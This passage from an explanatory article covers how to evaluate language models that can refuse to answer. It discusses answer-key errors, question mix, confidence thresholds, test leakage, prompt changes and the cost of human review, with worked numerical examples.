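The corrections in the third to fifth rows raised the score by 4.4 points without any change to the model. Adding ranges removed no questions, so the 1.9-point gain from that step came entirely from marking about 20 more answers correct. The last step made the test harder and lowered the score by 2.8 points. The final score is therefore close to the original, and comparing only those two scores hides how much the corrections mattered.

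For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads GPT-5 by 3.3 points on the finished benchmark. Most errors in an answer key lower every model's score, so they affect rankings less than error rates. They matter most for very reliable systems. If 2% of the reference answers are wrong, a system that is always right will appear to be wrong on 2% of the questions.

Checking every reference answer by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers often use models to decide which ones to check. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used four language models to flag suspicious labels in tests of fact-checking systems, and people then reviewed the flagged cases. The researchers corrected the wrong labels and moved the ambiguous examples to a separate dataset, which can still be used to test how systems handle unclear cases.

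This method finds only some of the errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes its count as a lower bound because people reviewed only the examples that an algorithm had flagged. If the models used for flagging give the same wrong answer as the answer key, they will probably miss that error.

### The mix of questions

Even with perfect grading, an error rate applies only to the mix of questions in the test. Suppose system A gets 10% of unfamiliar questions right and 30% wrong, and refuses the other 60%. On familiar questions, it gets 92% right and 3% wrong, and refuses 5%. If 80% of the questions are unfamiliar, its selective risk is

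$$\frac{0.8\times 0.30 + 0.2\times 0.03}{0.8\times 0.40 + 0.2\times 0.95} = \frac{0.246}{0.51} = 48.2\%.$$

If only 10% of the questions are unfamiliar, the risk is 6.4%. The next table adds system B, which is more careful with unfamiliar questions but makes more errors on familiar ones.

| | Unfamiliar: right / wrong / refused | Familiar: right / wrong / refused | Risk with 80% unfamiliar | Risk with 10% unfamiliar |
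|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10% / 30% / 60% | 92% / 3% / 5% | 48.2% | 6.4% |
| System B | 5% / 5% / 90% | 88% / 7% / 5% | 20.0% | 7.9% |

B looks far safer on a test with mostly unfamiliar questions, but A has the lower risk and answers more often when most questions are familiar. The mix of questions can also distort a comparison of one system before and after an update. If unfamiliar questions fall from 20% to 10% of the total, A's risk falls from 10.0% to 6.4% even if the update didn't change A's behavior.

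Benchmark designers often choose hard questions because a test that every model passes can't show which is best. The error rate on such a test doesn't predict the error rate in ordinary use. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 ordinary questions wrong, and a designer keeps those 50 and 95 of the other 950. The model's error rate on the new test is 50/145, or 34%, even though its rate on ordinary questions is 5%.

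Haas and colleagues selected questions in a similar way. Among questions that shared a source or closely resembled each other, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 then scored 3.5 to 4.4 points lower on the new benchmark than on the original, while o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. The selection may have especially lowered the scores of GPT-4o and the successors to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since models from one company probably share many gaps in knowledge. But the newer Gemini models showed no significant drop, so this can't be the whole explanation.

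The original SimpleQA also had an odd mix of questions. Nearly a third asked for a date, and 119 asked when Colombian towns were founded. Learning those founding dates could raise a model's accuracy by up to 2.7 percentage points.

An operator can estimate the error rate in use by testing the system on a random sample of real users' questions. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can report results for each type of question, and the operator can weight them by how often each type comes up. This works only if the test questions of each type resemble the ones the operator's users ask. The mix of questions can also change after launch, for example if people start to trust the system and ask it harder questions.

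### Thresholds on unfamiliar questions

A change in the mix of questions also affects how accurate a model is at a given confidence threshold. In 2020, Kamath and colleagues trained a small language model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on an even mix of similar questions and questions from another dataset. At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on the similar questions and 45% on the others.

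If each kind made up half of the answers at that confidence, 62.5% of those answers would be right. The score would then look accurate for the two kinds combined, even though it would be far too low for one and far too high for the other.

To improve the score, Kamath and colleagues trained a second model to predict which answers were right. Half of its examples were familiar questions, and half came from a third dataset not used in the test. At 80% accuracy, coverage rose from 48.2% to 56.1%, averaged over 20 pairs of datasets. Training the second model on familiar questions alone gave 53.7%, so unfamiliar examples help even when they come from a different source than the test questions. Ranking every right answer above every wrong one would have allowed 74.9% coverage, so most of the gap remained.

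The second model had almost no advantage when the test contained only one kind of question. An evaluator using a single dataset would have missed the problem and most of the remedy's benefit.

Recent results on larger models are mixed. The selective risk of Terven and colleagues' learned selector was about three times as high on NQ-Open as on TriviaQA, but Yang and colleagues report that their models' ability to judge which problems they could solve carried over to new datasets and subjects. The experiments used different tasks, and only Yang and colleagues trained the model itself to make the decision, so we can't tell which difference mattered. An operator should still recheck a threshold whenever the questions change, which requires new questions with known answers.

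The model can change too, which makes old labels misleading. Yang and colleagues labeled problems by whether the original model could solve them, then trained models to predict these labels. One form of this training left Qwen3-4B with 13% of its original performance in math and 21% in science. In science, its predictions matched the old labels more closely as its ability declined, so an evaluator who used those labels would have reported an improvement.

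Yang and colleagues avoided this by testing each trained model again with five attempts per math problem and counting a problem as solvable if any attempt was right. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would meet that standard 67% of the time, but a user who gets only one answer would get a wrong one 80% of the time. The standard for "solvable" therefore has to match how people use the system.

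### Thresholds chosen on the test questions

Kamath and colleagues report the highest coverage that met the accuracy target on the test questions themselves. Finding that figure requires knowing which answers are right, and an operator doesn't know that in advance. This advantage is probably small with 8,000 test questions in each mix, but it can be large when few answers remain.

Suppose the error limit is 10% and a confidence score is useless, so each answer has a 15% chance of being wrong whatever its score. The 20 most confident answers have a 40% chance of containing at most two errors and so meeting the limit. For the 200 most confident, the chance of meeting it is about 3%. An evaluator who tries every threshold has many chances to find one that meets the limit by luck, mostly at low coverage.

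The remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of questions and measure the risk on another, as a certified limit requires. The second set also has to produce enough answers. One error in 20 answers is compatible with a true risk from 0.1% to 25%, while 50 errors in 1,000 narrow the range to between 3.7% and 6.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in risk from 5% to 4%, an evaluator needs about 6,700 answers from each system. At 20% coverage, that takes more than 33,000 questions. Giving both systems the same questions can reduce this number, but only the questions that both answer contribute to the reduction.

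Matching coverage on the test questions is less of a problem, because it doesn't depend on which answers are right. Zhang and colleagues also left out questions on which any of the compared methods gave an unusable output, such as endless repetition. This makes refusals easier to compare, but an operator would still have to deal with the unusable outputs.

### Leaked questions and changed prompts

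A model may have seen the test questions, or very similar ones, during training. This leakage can distort a risk–coverage curve even more than an accuracy score, because the model is likely to be confident about answers it has memorized. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test questions leaked, and the model answers them all correctly and with its highest confidence. Its risk at 10% coverage is then zero, regardless of how well it answers new questions. If 20 of its next 100 answers are wrong, its risk at 20% coverage is 10%, although its error rate on those 100 unmemorized answers is 20%.

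Training on refusal examples can cause similar leakage. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that the Tülu models' training data included the training portion of CoCoNot, one of the 20 datasets in *AbstentionBench*, so these models were trained on questions like some of the test questions. They also warn that *AbstentionBench* scores may become inflated over time because the whole benchmark is public.

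Confidence scores also need protection from test questions leaking into the training data. Before fitting their probe, Zhang and colleagues removed any training question whose text also appeared in the test. This catches exact copies but not rewordings. Private questions are safer, but outsiders can't check their answer keys. Newly written questions avoid old leaks but may be easier or harder than the ones they replace.

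The effect of a changed prompt can also be mistaken for an improvement in the model. In Zong and colleagues' test, the "I don't know" prompt alone made Llama 3 8B refuse almost every question. If a developer changes the model and the prompt together, the result can't be clearly attributed to either. Testing the old and new models with each prompt separates the two effects. It can also show that which model is better depends on the prompt, in which case no single ranking is right.

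Small changes in settings may also affect scores. Haas and colleagues report an accuracy of 55.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA Verified, while Google DeepMind (2025) reports 54.5% for the same model and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The 0.8-point difference could easily come from rerunning the test. Gemini 3 Pro's 17.6-point gain is far too large to be explained by a rerun or by chance on 1,000 questions, though accuracy alone doesn't show whether the newer model also gives fewer wrong answers.

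### Costs outside the score

Some methods reduce risk by using more computing power. Semantic entropy, for example, required ten extra answers per question in Zhang and colleagues' tests. A probe adds very little computation per question, but someone first has to label a set of answers as right or wrong. The models that Yang and colleagues trained decide whether to pass a problem to a stronger system before attempting it. That decision used about 151 tokens (words or parts of words) in one test, and the operator also pays for the stronger system whenever a problem is passed on. Evaluators can report the computing cost and delay per question alongside risk and coverage, though prices change quickly.

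Human review of refused questions can cost far more. Suppose a review costs $h$, an error costs $E$, and reviewers get a share $q$ of the refused questions wrong. Refusing a question then saves money only if the system's chance of being wrong is greater than

$$\frac{h}{E} + q.$$

Suppose a system sends the questions it refuses to reviewers, who are wrong 10% of the time, and each error costs $40. If a review costs $4, the system should refuse when its chance of error is above 20%. If a review costs $16, it should refuse only above 50%. A developer who lowers selective risk by refusing questions with a 30% chance of error would therefore save money in the first case but lose money in the second.

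In the example with 100 questions, the system that always answers makes 40 errors. The cautious version makes 18 and sends 30 questions to reviewers, who get 3 wrong. This prevents 19 errors but requires 30 reviews, so it is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about 1.6 times as much as a review.

Refused questions can also create more review work than the available staff can handle. If a model receives 10,000 questions a day and each review takes five minutes, refusing 30% of them creates 250 hours of work a day, which requires about 31 people on eight-hour shifts. Refusing 35% would require about five more. Refused questions tend to be harder than average, so estimates based on typical questions are probably too low.

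An operator can run a small trial to measure how long reviewers take on refused questions and how often they are right. The harm from an error is harder to measure, partly because many errors go unnoticed. The user may also be the one harmed, while the operator pays for the review.
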